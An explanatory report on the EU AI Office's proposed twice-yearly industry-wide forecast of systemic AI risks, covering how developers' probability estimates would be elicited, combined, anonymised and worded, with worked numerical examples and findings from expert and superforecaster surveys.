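# Forecasting AI risks across developers: how estimates are elicited, combined and anonymised

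## The proposal for an industry-wide AI risk forecast

An industry-wide AI risk forecast is an estimate of how likely certain severe harms from AI are, or how soon AI models will be capable of causing them. It draws on the separate judgements of several developers, the companies that build advanced general-purpose AI models. On 27 March 2026 the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, discussed a plan for such a forecast with companies that have signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Twice a year, each developer would answer the same questions. An organiser would combine the answers into a single industry estimate and remove any information that links an answer to a company.

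The questions would cover the Code's "specified systemic risks". In the EU's AI Act, a systemic risk is a large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The Code specifies four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of human control over AI systems; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation of people. They are the obvious choice for a shared questionnaire because every developer that follows the Code's safety chapter has to assess all four.

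The discussion took place in the Signatory Taskforce, a group of signatories that the AI Office chairs. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to obtain and test forecasts, contributed to the discussion. Signatories asked how often they would have to answer and how answering would affect their compliance with the Code. The AI Office promised a concrete approach.

### Forecasts, resolution and calibration

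A probability forecast assigns a number between 0 and 100% to a statement about the future. Suppose three friends are planning a garden party for Saturday and wonder whether to hire a tent. If one of them asks the others whether the weather will be bad, they may mean different things by their replies. It would be better to ask everyone for the probability that the rain gauge in the garden will collect at least one millimetre between 2 and 6 p.m. This is a simple example of elicitation, a set procedure for getting a probability or a range from someone's judgement. The gauge, the millimetre and the hours are the resolution criteria, the written rule for deciding afterwards whether the event happened.

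If the three answers are 20%, 30% and 70%, the friends can combine them into one forecast, which is called aggregation, by taking the mean (40%) or the median, the middle answer (30%). If their rule is to hire the tent at anything above a third, they will hire it if they use the mean but not if they use the median. Saturday's weather alone can't prove that 40% was a bad forecast. Over time, they can check calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 40% chance of rain, it rains on about four in ten of those afternoons.

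Forecasting AI risk is harder than forecasting rain in ways that matter for the European plan. Some of the harms in question have never happened, so a record of hits and misses builds up more slowly. Developers also influence what they forecast, unlike the guests at the party. A developer that forecasts when it will have a more dangerous model is partly forecasting its own decisions about what to train and when to test it. It knows things about those decisions that no outsider does, but its forecast is never quite independent of its plans.

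### What the Code requires and what it permits

The AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose AI models, which it calls "providers", and further duties on those whose models carry systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Code is a voluntary tool that independent experts prepared and the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Signing and following it is one way for a company to show that it complies with the Act.

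The forecasting provisions in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* are in its Safety and Security chapter, drafted by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues. The chapter calls on each signatory to write a safety framework, which describes how the company assesses and reduces systemic risks and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The company must have the framework in place at least two weeks before it puts a model on the market. It must give the AI Office access to an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming the framework.

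A framework centres on risk tiers, which are levels of systemic risk that the developer defines and uses to decide which safeguards are needed. Under Measure 4.1, the tiers must be measurable and refer to a model's capabilities, though they may also refer to its tendencies or to estimates of risk. At least one tier must be above the level the model has reached. Developers must use tiers for the four specified risks, but may use a different kind of criterion for other systemic risks if tiers don't suit them.

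An invented developer makes this easier to picture. For cyber offence it defines three tiers:

- Tier 1: the model helps a beginner carry out known attacks.
- Tier 2: the model finds and exploits unknown flaws under an expert's guidance.
- Tier 3: the model breaks into a well-defended network with no human help.

The developer's best model so far is at Tier 2. Under Measure 1.1, point (2)(c), the developer must estimate in its framework when it "reasonably" foresees having a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its existing models has reached, which here means giving a date, or a spread of dates, for Tier 3. It must do the same for every other systemic risk for which it has tiers, justify each estimate, and disclose the assumptions and uncertainties behind it.

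The estimate required by this duty covers only the developer's own models. It concerns a level on the developer's scale, mostly a level of capability, rather than the probability that anyone comes to harm. The trigger is to "have" a model, with no mention of releasing it, so on a natural reading an unreleased model counts. The duty continues after the developer reaches Tier 3, because Measure 4.1 requires the developer to keep an unreached tier on its scale, which the estimate then covers.

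The Code allows developers to give their estimates as "time ranges or probability distributions". The invented developer could write only "between January and September 2027", or it could give a 10% chance of reaching Tier 3 by the end of 2026, 50% by the middle of 2027 and 90% by the end of 2028. The second estimate is much more useful to an organiser. A bare range doesn't show whether the developer is 50% or 95% sure that the date falls inside it, so ranges from two companies have no meaningful average. An industry-wide forecast that uses probabilities would therefore require more from some developers than the Code does.

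The same point adds that a developer's estimates "may take into account aggregate forecasts, surveys, and other estimates produced with other providers". This is the legal basis for the Taskforce's plan, but it only permits a developer to use an industry estimate as an input. It does not require the developer to help produce one, or to revise its own estimate after seeing the result. Developers also do not seem to be allowed to submit the industry figure in place of their own, since each must estimate when it will itself cross its next tier and justify the answer.

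Measure 3.1 includes a second, broader use of forecasting. When a developer analyses a systemic risk, it must gather "model-independent information", meaning information that doesn't come from testing the model itself. Samwald and colleagues list eight kinds of method as examples, from web searches and literature reviews to public consultations. One is forecasting general trends, such as algorithmic efficiency (how much computation it takes to reach a given level of performance), the use of computing power, the supply of data and the use of energy. Another is expert interviews or panels. No particular method is compulsory. The trends are also only indirectly related to risk. A forecast that training will take half as much computation in two years helps to estimate how soon a risk tier might be reached only when it is combined with a view of what the extra capability would make possible.

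If the questionnaire asked for the probability of actual harm, the relevant provision would be Measure 3.4, which requires signatories to estimate "the probability and severity of harm" for each systemic risk, using at least state-of-the-art methods. The estimate can be a verbal score such as "moderate" or "critical", so a developer can follow the Code fully without writing down a percentage for, say, a mass-casualty biological attack. Measure 1.1 is the better basis for a shared forecast about timing, since a forecast about harm would often require numbers that the developer has had no legal reason to produce.

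A developer must also assess its framework at least every twelve months after it places a model on the market, considering how it expects to develop and use its models over the following year. Under Measure 3.5, on monitoring models after release, developers are to make "best efforts" to gather information that helps with the timeline estimates. So the Code already calls for developers to revisit their forecasts as they learn how their models behave. A questionnaire twice a year would be more frequent than the annual minimum, which may be why the timing came up in March.

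### Who would take part

In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 companies and organisations as signatories of the whole Code, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The American developer xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter, the chapter that matters for a risk forecast. An April copy of the Commission's list, closer in time to the Taskforce's discussion, had 28 names besides xAI. Eight of those, none of them large developers, had gone by September, and one new name had been added. Taskforce membership is optional for signatories, and most have joined, according to the Commission's account in *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance* (Werner, 2026).

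Fewer companies have something to forecast than either list suggests, because the safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models. The chapter's chairs and vice-chairs assumed when writing it that about 5 to 15 companies would fall under the systemic-risk duties, they explained in a statement accompanying the text on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They also warned that the number could grow. The AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), and the chairs cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed that threshold within a few years unless the Commission adjusted it.

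A pool of 5 to 15 developers is small for a forecast. If ten developers answer and one raises its estimate from 10% to 60%, the group's mean rises by five percentage points. With five developers, it rises by ten. A reader who sees only the industry figure can't tell whether one company raised its estimate sharply or the whole group raised theirs slightly.

Meta declined to sign the Code, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*. Neither Meta nor the Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek were on the September list. The AI Act still binds companies that haven't signed if they offer their models in the EU. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, these companies should demonstrate compliance by other means, such as an analysis of the gaps between their own measures and the Code's, and should expect more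 requests for information. The AI Office may therefore learn a good deal about their risk assessments. But they have no seat in the Taskforce, and an "industry estimate" without them would cover only the companies that signed.

### Why pool the answers

The argument for pooling estimates is that no single company can say much about the state of the whole frontier, and outsiders can say less. Each developer knows about its own unreleased models, their test results and its plans for the next training run, but it knows little more about its competitors than the public does.

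Suppose five developers have released models at the same level on a common scale for cyber offence, and one of them has an unreleased model that has already passed most of the tests for the next level. Each developer estimates the probability that it will have a model at that next level within six months. The one with the unreleased model answers 95% and the other four answer 15% each, so the mean is 31%. From the mean, the four learn that some other developer is much closer than they are, which they could otherwise only have guessed. They might have to change their safeguards as a result, since other companies can probably soon build what one company can build now.

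An industry estimate can mislead, as this example shows. The 31% is the average of five companies' estimates about themselves, not the probability that at least one of them reaches that point. That probability must be at least 95% if the first developer is right about itself, and it is often the one policymakers will care about. Publishing the 31% would then give them false reassurance, even though every developer answered honestly and the arithmetic was correct.

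The AI Office already has access to every signatory's unredacted timeline estimates, but the estimates aren't comparable. Developers define their tiers differently and may choose between ranges and distributions. The AI Office could read all the frameworks and form a view, but computing anything from them would take a lot of guesswork about what each company meant. Asking every developer the same question would give it comparable numbers. It would also benefit the developers, who don't receive one another's unredacted frameworks.

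In their 2025 statement, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, the chairs complained that nobody at the AI Office had the job of scanning the frontier of AI development and considering what it meant for the Office's work. They recommended a dedicated foresight unit. A regular forecast from the developers would give such a unit some of the information it would need, but wouldn't replace it.

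The industry forecast could also help developers set their own safety margins. When a developer judges whether a risk is acceptable, Measure 4.1 requires it to leave a margin for error, and Samwald and colleagues name the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" as one of the uncertainties involved. There is little track record so far. If the forecast ran for some years on questions whose answers eventually became known, a developer could see whether such estimates had tended to be too early or too late, and widen its margin accordingly.

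### The respondents are the regulated companies

The main doubt about the plan is that the people answering the questions work for the companies that the AI Office regulates. When the Taskforce met in March, the Office could not yet enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It has been able to since 2 August 2026, as The Brussels Times reported in *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. Any future round of the forecast would therefore take place between the companies and a regulator that can enforce the rules against them.

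This makes the signatories' question about compliance important, because a forecast can have consequences under the Code. A developer must reassess its framework early if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework will no longer be adequate, for example because a model is "likely to develop materially changed capabilities". Under Measure 4.2, it must act before going further if it can reasonably foresee that a model's risks will soon be unacceptable. Crossing a tier does not by itself make a risk unacceptable. But if a company tells an organiser that it sees a 70% chance of reaching the next tier within six months, that estimate is on record and relevant to both provisions, so the company might prefer to say 30%.

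Under the Code's recitals, the AI Office will understand information about future developments as "subject to change", so a developer should not get into trouble merely because an expected model does not arrive by the date it gave. The recitals also apply the AI Act's confidentiality rules to what signatories send to the AI Office "in adherence to this Chapter". It is less clear whether that phrase covers answers to an optional questionnaire, especially if they go to an outside organiser first.

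The plan also includes the other obvious remedy, anonymity. But the AI Office already holds a named estimate from each developer's framework. A company that writes 2028 there and 2027 in the questionnaire would have to explain the difference if anyone matched the two, so the safe course is to copy the framework's answer. If every developer did this, the exercise would still be useful for tidying up existing estimates and putting them on a common scale, but it would not reveal beliefs that developers had kept out of their frameworks. Much therefore depends on whether developers answer more candidly when their answers are pooled than when they are named.

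### Where the proposal stands

As of late November 2026, no public document setting out the concrete approach that the AI Office promised has been found, on the Commission's site or elsewhere. The latest Taskforce meeting for which a public account has been found is the fourth, on 17 July 2026, though there may have been a later one.

CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* does not list forecasting among the topics discussed. On safety, the AI Office presented ways to learn from how people use a model after its release. Participants also discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, in which a developer reserves the right to go ahead with more capable models on the grounds that competitors are deploying potentially unsafe ones. The forecast may have come up in the closing overview of current initiatives under the Code, but the summary does not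 list those initiatives. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, a German trade article on the AI Office's own report of 3 August, also focuses on monitoring, marginal risk and copyright.

Both safety topics are still relevant to the forecast. The Code expects developers to collect evidence for their timelines through monitoring after release. A developer could also misuse an industry estimate to invoke a marginal-risk clause, by citing a high figure as a sign that its rivals are about to reach a dangerous tier anyway. The AI Office's position in July was that such clauses are only for exceptional circumstances and need appropriate safeguards. A forecast of what unnamed competitors might do looks like weak grounds for invoking one.

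The Commission's more recent work on the safety chapter has focused on topics other than forecasting. Its *Call for participants* seeks experts for a workshop on embedded evaluations of models with systemic risk. On 28 October it published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis that gives guidance on who inside a company must answer for systemic risk. The Code divides that work into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. A developer that receives a questionnaire about its future models will have to decide which of the people in these roles fills it in.

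## Choosing who answers for each developer

The respondent is the person or team that gives a developer's answer. An organiser could ask each developer for one official answer, question several employees of each company separately (with or without publishing their names), or set up a mixed panel of developers' staff, outside experts and trained forecasters. The choice affects how much private information reaches the forecast, who can block or change an answer, and whether a different answer in a later round means that anyone has changed their mind.

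### Official answers, staff surveys and mixed panels

An official answer can draw on everything the company knows, including test results for unreleased models, the dates of planned training runs and the attacks its security team has seen. Few employees see all of this, and no outsider does. But everyone who has to approve the answer can change it. If the evaluation team estimates a 40% chance of reaching the next risk tier within a year, a lawyer can ask for 25%, and the organiser won't see the original estimate. Rounds are easier to compare because the respondent is always the company, but a fall from 40% to 25% might be due to a new test result or to a change in who approves the answer.

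When employees answer for themselves, nobody edits their numbers, and the organiser can see disagreements that an official answer would hide. But each employee knows less than the whole company, and confidentiality agreements may stop them from using what they know. The company can also obstruct a survey by telling staff not to reply or by choosing who is invited. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* lists signs of a healthy risk culture, including anonymous staff surveys and not retaliating against people who give "competent authorities" information about systemic risks. These are only examples of good practice, but an employee who answers the AI Office may still be better protected than one who answers a private research institute.

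Staff surveys are also hard to compare over time, because people change jobs. Suppose four employees of company A answer 10%, 10%, 20% and 60%, a mean of 25%, while four at company B answer 10%, 10%, 20% and 20%, a mean of 15%. If the employee who said 60% moves from A to B, A's mean falls to 13% and B's rises to 24%, although none of the eight has changed their estimate.

No developer can veto the result of a mixed panel, and an organiser can keep asking the same people for years. The Forecasting Research Institute has run such a panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), since June 2025. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes how the panel's eighth wave repeated a question from the first about AI's effect on society. However, the people answering can change even in a standing panel. Members of the European Central Bank's Survey of Professional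 Forecasters often skip rounds, leave or join, so its average can move simply because different people answered. A mixed panel also gathers little private information, because any developers' staff on it speak only for themselves and are still bound by their confidentiality agreements.

One official answer per developer seems the best core for the European plan, because only the developers can add private information. An outside panel can forecast from public evidence without the Taskforce's help. The organiser should publish such a panel's forecast next to the developers' figure, without pooling the two. If ten developers say 40% and 300 outsiders say 10%, the mean of all 310 answers is 11%, so the developers' information barely affects the result.

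### How a company could form its answer

An official answer can draw on several people's opinions. Suppose the questionnaire asks the invented developer with three tiers for cyber offence how likely it is to have a Tier 3 model within twelve months, meaning one that breaks into a well-defended network with no human help. A coordinator puts the question to three people: an evaluator who tests the company's models, an engineer who defends its networks, and a member of the policy team. Each writes down a probability and the reasons for it before any meeting. If they met first, they would tend to move their estimates towards the first number spoken, and junior staff might not want to contradict a senior colleague.

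The evaluator writes 60%, the security engineer 25% and the policy specialist 5%, which gives a mean of 30%. When they meet, the policy specialist, who thought the next large training run would start in the autumn, learns from the evaluator that it starts in March and moves to 35%. The other two keep their numbers, so the mean rises to 40%. The evaluator points to how fast the latest test scores have risen, while the engineer replies that the test networks, unlike real ones, have no staff watching for intruders.

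The company should send the organiser the 40% together with the three estimates behind it, or at least the range from 25% to 60%. The meeting corrected a factual mistake but did not settle the disagreement about whether success in tests carries over to real networks, and sending only the 40% would hide that. The range shows only how much three people disagree, not where the company is, say, 90% sure the true value lies.

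Disagreement of this kind can be large. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) split the variation in LEAP's forecasts into each expert's own uncertainty and the differences between experts. The differences accounted for 51% of the total, so an average that dropped them would leave out about half the variation. Colleagues who share evidence and an employer probably disagree less, but a company won't know how much less unless it collects their estimates separately.

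Before seeing any estimates, the company should also decide who will give them and how to combine them. In the example, the median after the meeting is 35% and the mean is 40%, so a manager who chose between them afterwards could pick the result they preferred.

### Who could own and check the answer

For the Code's four risk responsibilities, Measure 8.1 describes an arrangement that the AI Office will presume sufficient. The measure doesn't mention a shared forecast, so the last column of this table is only a suggestion.

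| Responsibility | Who would hold it | Possible part in the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A risk or audit committee of the board | Reads the answer and the spread, and asks about any gap between the answer and the company's framework |
| Ownership | Executives who run research or products | Supply the plans for training and release |
| Support and monitoring | An executive such as a chief risk officer | Collects the separate estimates and signs the answer |
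| Assurance | A head of internal audit, for example | Checks that staff wrote their estimates before the meeting and that nobody altered the result |

The head of research knows the plans best but has a stake in the answer, since a high estimate could lead to safeguards that slow the research. The chief risk officer is a better person to make responsible for the answer, because the Code's arrangement includes risk assessments in that job and excludes running research or products. Under Measure 8.2, the company should also give people in these roles access to information, which here would have to include test results for unreleased models.

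This separation is weaker in small companies. They need at least one executive to support and monitor risk management, but the Code doesn't repeat the condition that this person not work on research or products. A small developer's answer may therefore come from the executive with the most to lose from it. As the European Commission notes in its October analysis, each company must describe in its safety framework how it allocates these responsibilities, so the AI Office could at least check the signer's other duties.

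### How the choice of people changes the result

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term risks from AI. Bensinger worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit whose researchers tend to give very high estimates of AI risk. The people he asked worked at OpenAI, DeepMind, MIRI and three other research institutes and funders, or had recently left OpenAI. Forty-four (38%) answered. Respondents could state their employer, and 27 did. None of the 27 named DeepMind, although some of the 17 who left the field blank may have worked there. Bensinger had invited no other AI developer, so OpenAI's staff were the only developer employees that readers could identify in the results.

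The number of people invited was partly a guess, because a contact at OpenAI posted the survey in a chat channel with 85 members, asked only those who fitted the description to reply, and estimated how many fitted it. To know each company's response rate, an organiser has to agree a list of names beforehand.

For one question, respondents estimated how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. The mean was about 21% among OpenAI staff, 80% among the five respondents who named MIRI as their employer, and 40% across all 44 respondents. Because the results were published by employer, readers can calculate that the overall mean would have been about 35% without the five from MIRI, who made up roughly a ninth of the sample.

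Another survey of AI risk researchers that year gave a mean of 23% and a median of 10% for an existential catastrophe due to AI, compared with 40% and 30% in Bensinger's survey. Its question was, if anything, broader, because it also covered deliberate misuse. Only one of the 43 respondents who named an employer was from MIRI. The scarcity of MIRI respondents can explain only part of the gap, because Bensinger's mean is still 35% without his MIRI respondents. The rest probably comes from differences in the other organisations on each list, the wording, and who chose to reply.

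LEAP's organisers had more control over who took part. According to Murphy and colleagues, they sought prominent people whom policymakers would be likely to consult: highly cited computer scientists, well-known economists, key technical staff at leading AI companies and influential policy experts. For an earlier tournament on existential risk, the same institute contacted organisations and advertised on blogs and Twitter, then chose 80 experts from the hundreds who expressed interest. When people are invited for their prominence, who takes part depends less on enthusiasm for the topic, although those invited can still decline.

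LEAP's expert panel had 339 members, 76 of them from industry. The 277 experts who answered *Wave 2* (2025) were 63 computer scientists, 57 industry professionals, 60 economists and 97 policy researchers. If the whole panel received the questionnaire, 75% of the industry members answered, compared with 84% of the others. This modest gap suggests that industry staff are somewhat harder to keep in a panel.

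In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute put the same questions to experts, 58 "superforecasters" and 1,022 members of the public. Most of the superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a US government forecasting tournament. The median expert put the chance of a major AI-driven harm event by 2050 at 62%, the median superforecaster at 70% and the median member of the public at 35%. The agreement between experts and superforecasters suggests that the experts' figure isn't just a product of working in the field.

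Among the experts, Murphy and colleagues found no systematic difference between industry professionals and the other groups. This is some evidence that working in the industry doesn't by itself lead people to expect faster or slower progress. It is weaker evidence about developers' own staff, because the industry group is broader than the companies that build the most advanced models. It also doesn't extend to leaders of the big AI companies, who had publicly predicted human-level or superhuman AI by 2026 to 2029. The average expert gave only a 23% chance to the panel's "rapid" scenario, the one closest to those predictions. An official answer that follows the chief executive's public view could therefore differ greatly from the estimates of ordinary staff.

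At the other extreme, people volunteer for the sample because of what they believe. In September 2026 the non-profit organisation Palisade Research published video testimonials by current and former OpenAI and Google DeepMind researchers. A Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, describes the project as an attempt by people worried about AI to reach the public directly. Neel Nanda, a DeepMind research scientist, puts the chance that AI leads to human extinction at 10% or more. The videos show that some people inside these companies are very worried and willing to say so under their own names, but not how many share that view, because a colleague who thinks the risk is negligible has no reason to record a testimonial.

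For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked a much larger sample, more than 4,000 AI researchers, to name their biggest worry, and only 3% named existential risk. This doesn't contradict Nanda, because the researchers work across the whole field, and someone who sees a 10% chance of extinction might still name a harm that is already happening. But an organiser that took its respondents from the videos would get far more alarmed answers than one that drew names at random from a staff list.

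### When developers decline

The same problem arises when whole companies stay out. Suppose six developers would give these probabilities of having a model at the next level of cyber capability within a year: 5%, 10%, 10%, 15%, 40% and 60%. If all of them answer, the mean is 23% and the median is 12.5%. If the two with the highest estimates decline, the mean and median both fall to 10%. If those two join the next round and no one's estimate has changed, the mean returns to 23%, and readers will think the industry has become alarmed.

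The most worried developers are plausibly the most likely to decline to answer, since a high estimate is awkward for a company whose regulator may see it. But a developer that expects nothing dangerous may also decline, because it thinks the exercise is a waste of time. So the organiser can't correct the average by assuming that the missing answers were high.

The organiser can instead publish the lowest and highest values the mean could take. The four answers add up to 40 percentage points, so the mean for all six developers would be 7% if both missing answers were 0%, and 40% if both were 100%. The true mean of 23% lies within that range, whereas publishing only the four developers' mean of 10% would have misled readers. To compare rounds, the organiser should use only the developers that answered both times, whose mean in this example is 10% in each round. It should do this sparingly,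 because figures for smaller groups make it easier to work out what one company said.

If a large developer doesn't answer, it would be better for the organiser to publish the estimate anyway. If publication required an answer from everyone, any developer that disliked the likely result could block it by not replying. The organiser should state how many developers were invited and how many answered, and label the result "an estimate from four of six developers", for example, rather than "an industry estimate". Readers would also need to know that a large developer is missing.

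How much a missing answer matters depends on the question. Suppose the forecast concerns the chance that at least one developer reaches a certain capability. If the participating companies' answers are sound and imply a 30% chance that at least one of them gets there, the chance for the whole industry is at least 30%. An incomplete round therefore still gives policymakers a minimum. An average doesn't provide one, because the missing answer could raise or lower it.

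### Developers outside the Code

Developers that haven't signed the Code, such as Meta and DeepSeek, would be absent from every round unless the organiser invited them separately. Outside forecasters can partly fill this gap by using public evidence, such as released models, published test results and spending plans, to estimate when these developers will reach a given capability. LEAP has already asked its panel about AI research and development and about leading technology companies' hiring and valuations, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

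A panel of outsiders would know nothing about non-signatories' unreleased models. The organiser can gauge how much this matters by having the panel forecast the signatories as well. If outsiders give five signatories an average of 20% and the companies' own answers average 35%, the outsiders are probably missing something, and their 20% for Meta may be too low as well. The organiser shouldn't add 15 points to Meta's figure, because the gap may differ from company to company and the signatories may be wrong. It should publish the outsiders' estimate for each non-signatory separately and never include it in the average as if the company had answered.

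## Writing questions that every developer understands in the same way

Developers write their own risk tiers, so the timeline estimates they make under the Code refer to different events. Suppose company A has already reached its biological tier for models that help beginners, and expects to reach its next tier, for models that help state weapons programmes, in 2029. Company B expects to reach its tier for beginners in 2027. The average of the two estimates is 2028, a year in which neither company expects to reach a new tier.

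### What the companies' own tiers cover

The *Issue Brief* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, sets out the biological tiers of six member companies as of May 2025. Three of the six show how much the details differ.

| Company and tier | Who gets the help | What it helps them do | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CBRN-3 | People with a basic science or engineering background | Obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Online resources of 2023 |
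| OpenAI, High | "Novices" with a basic relevant technical background | Create known biological or chemical threats | Tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind | An actor with few resources | Cause a mass-casualty event | No stated baseline |

Companies even use the same level names differently. OpenAI put help for novices at "High", while Microsoft put help for low-skilled people at "Critical", its top level, and used "High" for help to people with some scientific education. OpenAI's "High" may therefore be close to Microsoft's "Critical". Companies also revise their frameworks, so an organiser would have to compare the versions in force when a round begins.

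The choice of baseline alone can reverse an answer. In a hypothetical trial, 4 of 100 beginners complete a laboratory task with the tools of 2021, 10 of 100 with the online resources of 2023, and 20 of 100 with a new AI model. Two companies agree that help is significant if it at least triples the success rate. One uses the 2021 baseline, finds a fivefold increase and says the model has crossed its tier, while the other uses the 2023 baseline, finds a twofold increase and says it hasn't.

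The Frontier Model Forum describes an emerging consensus on one threshold, "non-expert uplift". A model crosses it if it significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with other available resources. This definition settles whose abilities matter, but the Forum acknowledges that nobody has defined "significant" and that the right baseline is an open question. Comparing the model with the resources available in a fixed year keeps the baseline from shifting as other tools improve, though it may become too rigid as the wider risk changes. The Forum also thinks a single test is unlikely to show unequivocally that a model has crossed the threshold, and recommends judging several kinds of evidence together.

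Two companies could follow that advice and reach different verdicts on the same model, so although it is sensible for a company deciding whether to add safeguards, a forecast needs a more precise rule. For example, the threshold might be met if, in a controlled trial, at least 30% of participants without a biology degree complete a harmless laboratory task within eight weeks with the model's help, compared with at most 10% of those who have only the online resources of 2023. Developers could keep their own tiers and say roughly where this result would fall in them. The drawback is that they would be forecasting the result of a trial, which is only a stand-in for the danger.

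### Choosing the event

Question writers must also choose whether to ask about the respondent's own models or any company's. Questions about a developer's own models draw on what only that developer knows, but each developer is then forecasting a different event. If developers instead estimate the chance that at least one company will have a certain model, they all forecast the same event, though each answer is largely a guess about competitors. Asking both questions takes little extra effort and allows a consistency check, because the chance that at least one company will have the model can't be lower than the chance that the respondent's own company will.

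An organiser can ask about a capability or about the harm it might cause. Policymakers ultimately care about harm, but harm also depends on attackers, defenders and luck, which a developer may know no more about than anyone else. The organiser also has to specify how much harm counts. For a major AI-driven harm event, the Forecasting Research Institute set the minimum at 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) defined a catastrophic outcome as, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The two definitions use the same financial threshold, but their death thresholds differ by a factor of 20,000.

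Respondents also need to know whether to assume that safeguards are working. The term "capability threshold" doesn't make this clear. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, defined it by a model's capabilities together with adequate safeguards, but warned that others use it for capabilities alone. If a model could help a beginner make a weapon but refuses to, its developer might say that the model had or hadn't crossed the threshold, depending on the definition.

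Estimates can change a lot depending on which safeguards a question specifies. For *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology, and 22 top generalist forecasters, for the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert put the chance at 1.25% if AI had enabled half of non-experts to synthesise live influenza virus. That fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against "jailbreaking" (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and the law required sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. If an organiser left safeguards out of the question, the same person could give either figure.

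A question about when dangerous capabilities will arrive is clearest if it asks about models with their safeguards switched off. Questions about harm should instead describe the safeguards respondents should assume.

### Questions that begin with "if"

Such a description makes a question conditional, meaning that the respondent estimates what would happen if some statement were true. In its wave on major risks, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's panel how likely AI was to cause a global catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Panellists answered once for slow progress, in which AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and once for rapid progress, in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030.

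| Catastrophe by | Median expert, slow progress | Median expert, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Rapid progress multiplies the risk by five over the longer periods and by about twelve up to 2030. A single unconditional question would not have shown this. Two panellists who answered it with 2% and 10% might have disagreed only about whether rapid progress was coming, not about its effect on the risk.

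Calculating an overall risk from conditional answers requires the probability of each condition, and the organiser should ask for those probabilities directly. If a forecaster gives rapid progress a 20% chance and slow progress 80%, the table's risks for 2100 combine to an overall risk of 3.6% (a fifth of 10% plus four fifths of 2%). LEAP's figure of 23% for its rapid scenario came from asking panellists what share of the panel would choose that scenario in 2030 as the closest match to reality. This differs from the probability of the scenario, because someone who was certain that progress would be slower but expected a quarter of colleagues to call it rapid would have answered 25%. The institute first presented the figure as an ordinary probability and changed its report after readers objected.

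Conditions can also come true sooner than forecasters expect. In the biorisk study, the median expert put the annual risk of the epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Someone who gave both answers could have assigned that condition a probability of at most 20%, because a 20% chance of a 1.5% risk accounts for the whole 0.3%. Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. But by April 2025, a few months after they answered, the Forecasting Research Institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio had found that OpenAI's o3 model could already do so. AI had probably also reached a second capability in the study, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

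Quoting the 0.3% as the experts' view of the present would therefore be wrong. The 1.5% is closer, but it doesn't measure today's risk either, because safeguards and other capabilities have also changed. An organiser who runs a forecast twice a year should check every condition against the latest test results before each round opens and again before publication.

Conditional questions can also get developers to say what a test result would mean before they know whether it suits them. METR (2025), an organisation that tests what AI models can do, ran a pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute in which eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters took part. For one question, participants supposed that AI had matched top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027, and estimated the probability that the rate of AI progress would then more than triple.

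### Dates, probabilities and the effect of wording

For questions about timing, the organiser can fix a date and ask for a probability ("How likely is this by the end of 2027?"), or fix a probability and ask for a date ("By when is there a 50% chance of this?"). The two forms should give consistent answers. For example, the invented developer gave a 10% chance of reaching Tier 3 by the end of 2026, 50% by the middle of 2027 and 90% by the end of 2028. A straight line between the last two points gives a probability of about 63% by the end of 2027.

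The form of a question can greatly change the answers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 AI researchers that AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran in 2023. AI Impacts asked half of them for probabilities at fixed dates and the other half for dates at fixed probabilities. Each person gave three pairs of a year and a probability, and AI Impacts fitted a smooth curve to them. For machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, the 50% point was 34 years away with fixed dates and 17 years away with fixed probabilities. AI Impacts doesn't know which form is more accurate and gives both equal weight.

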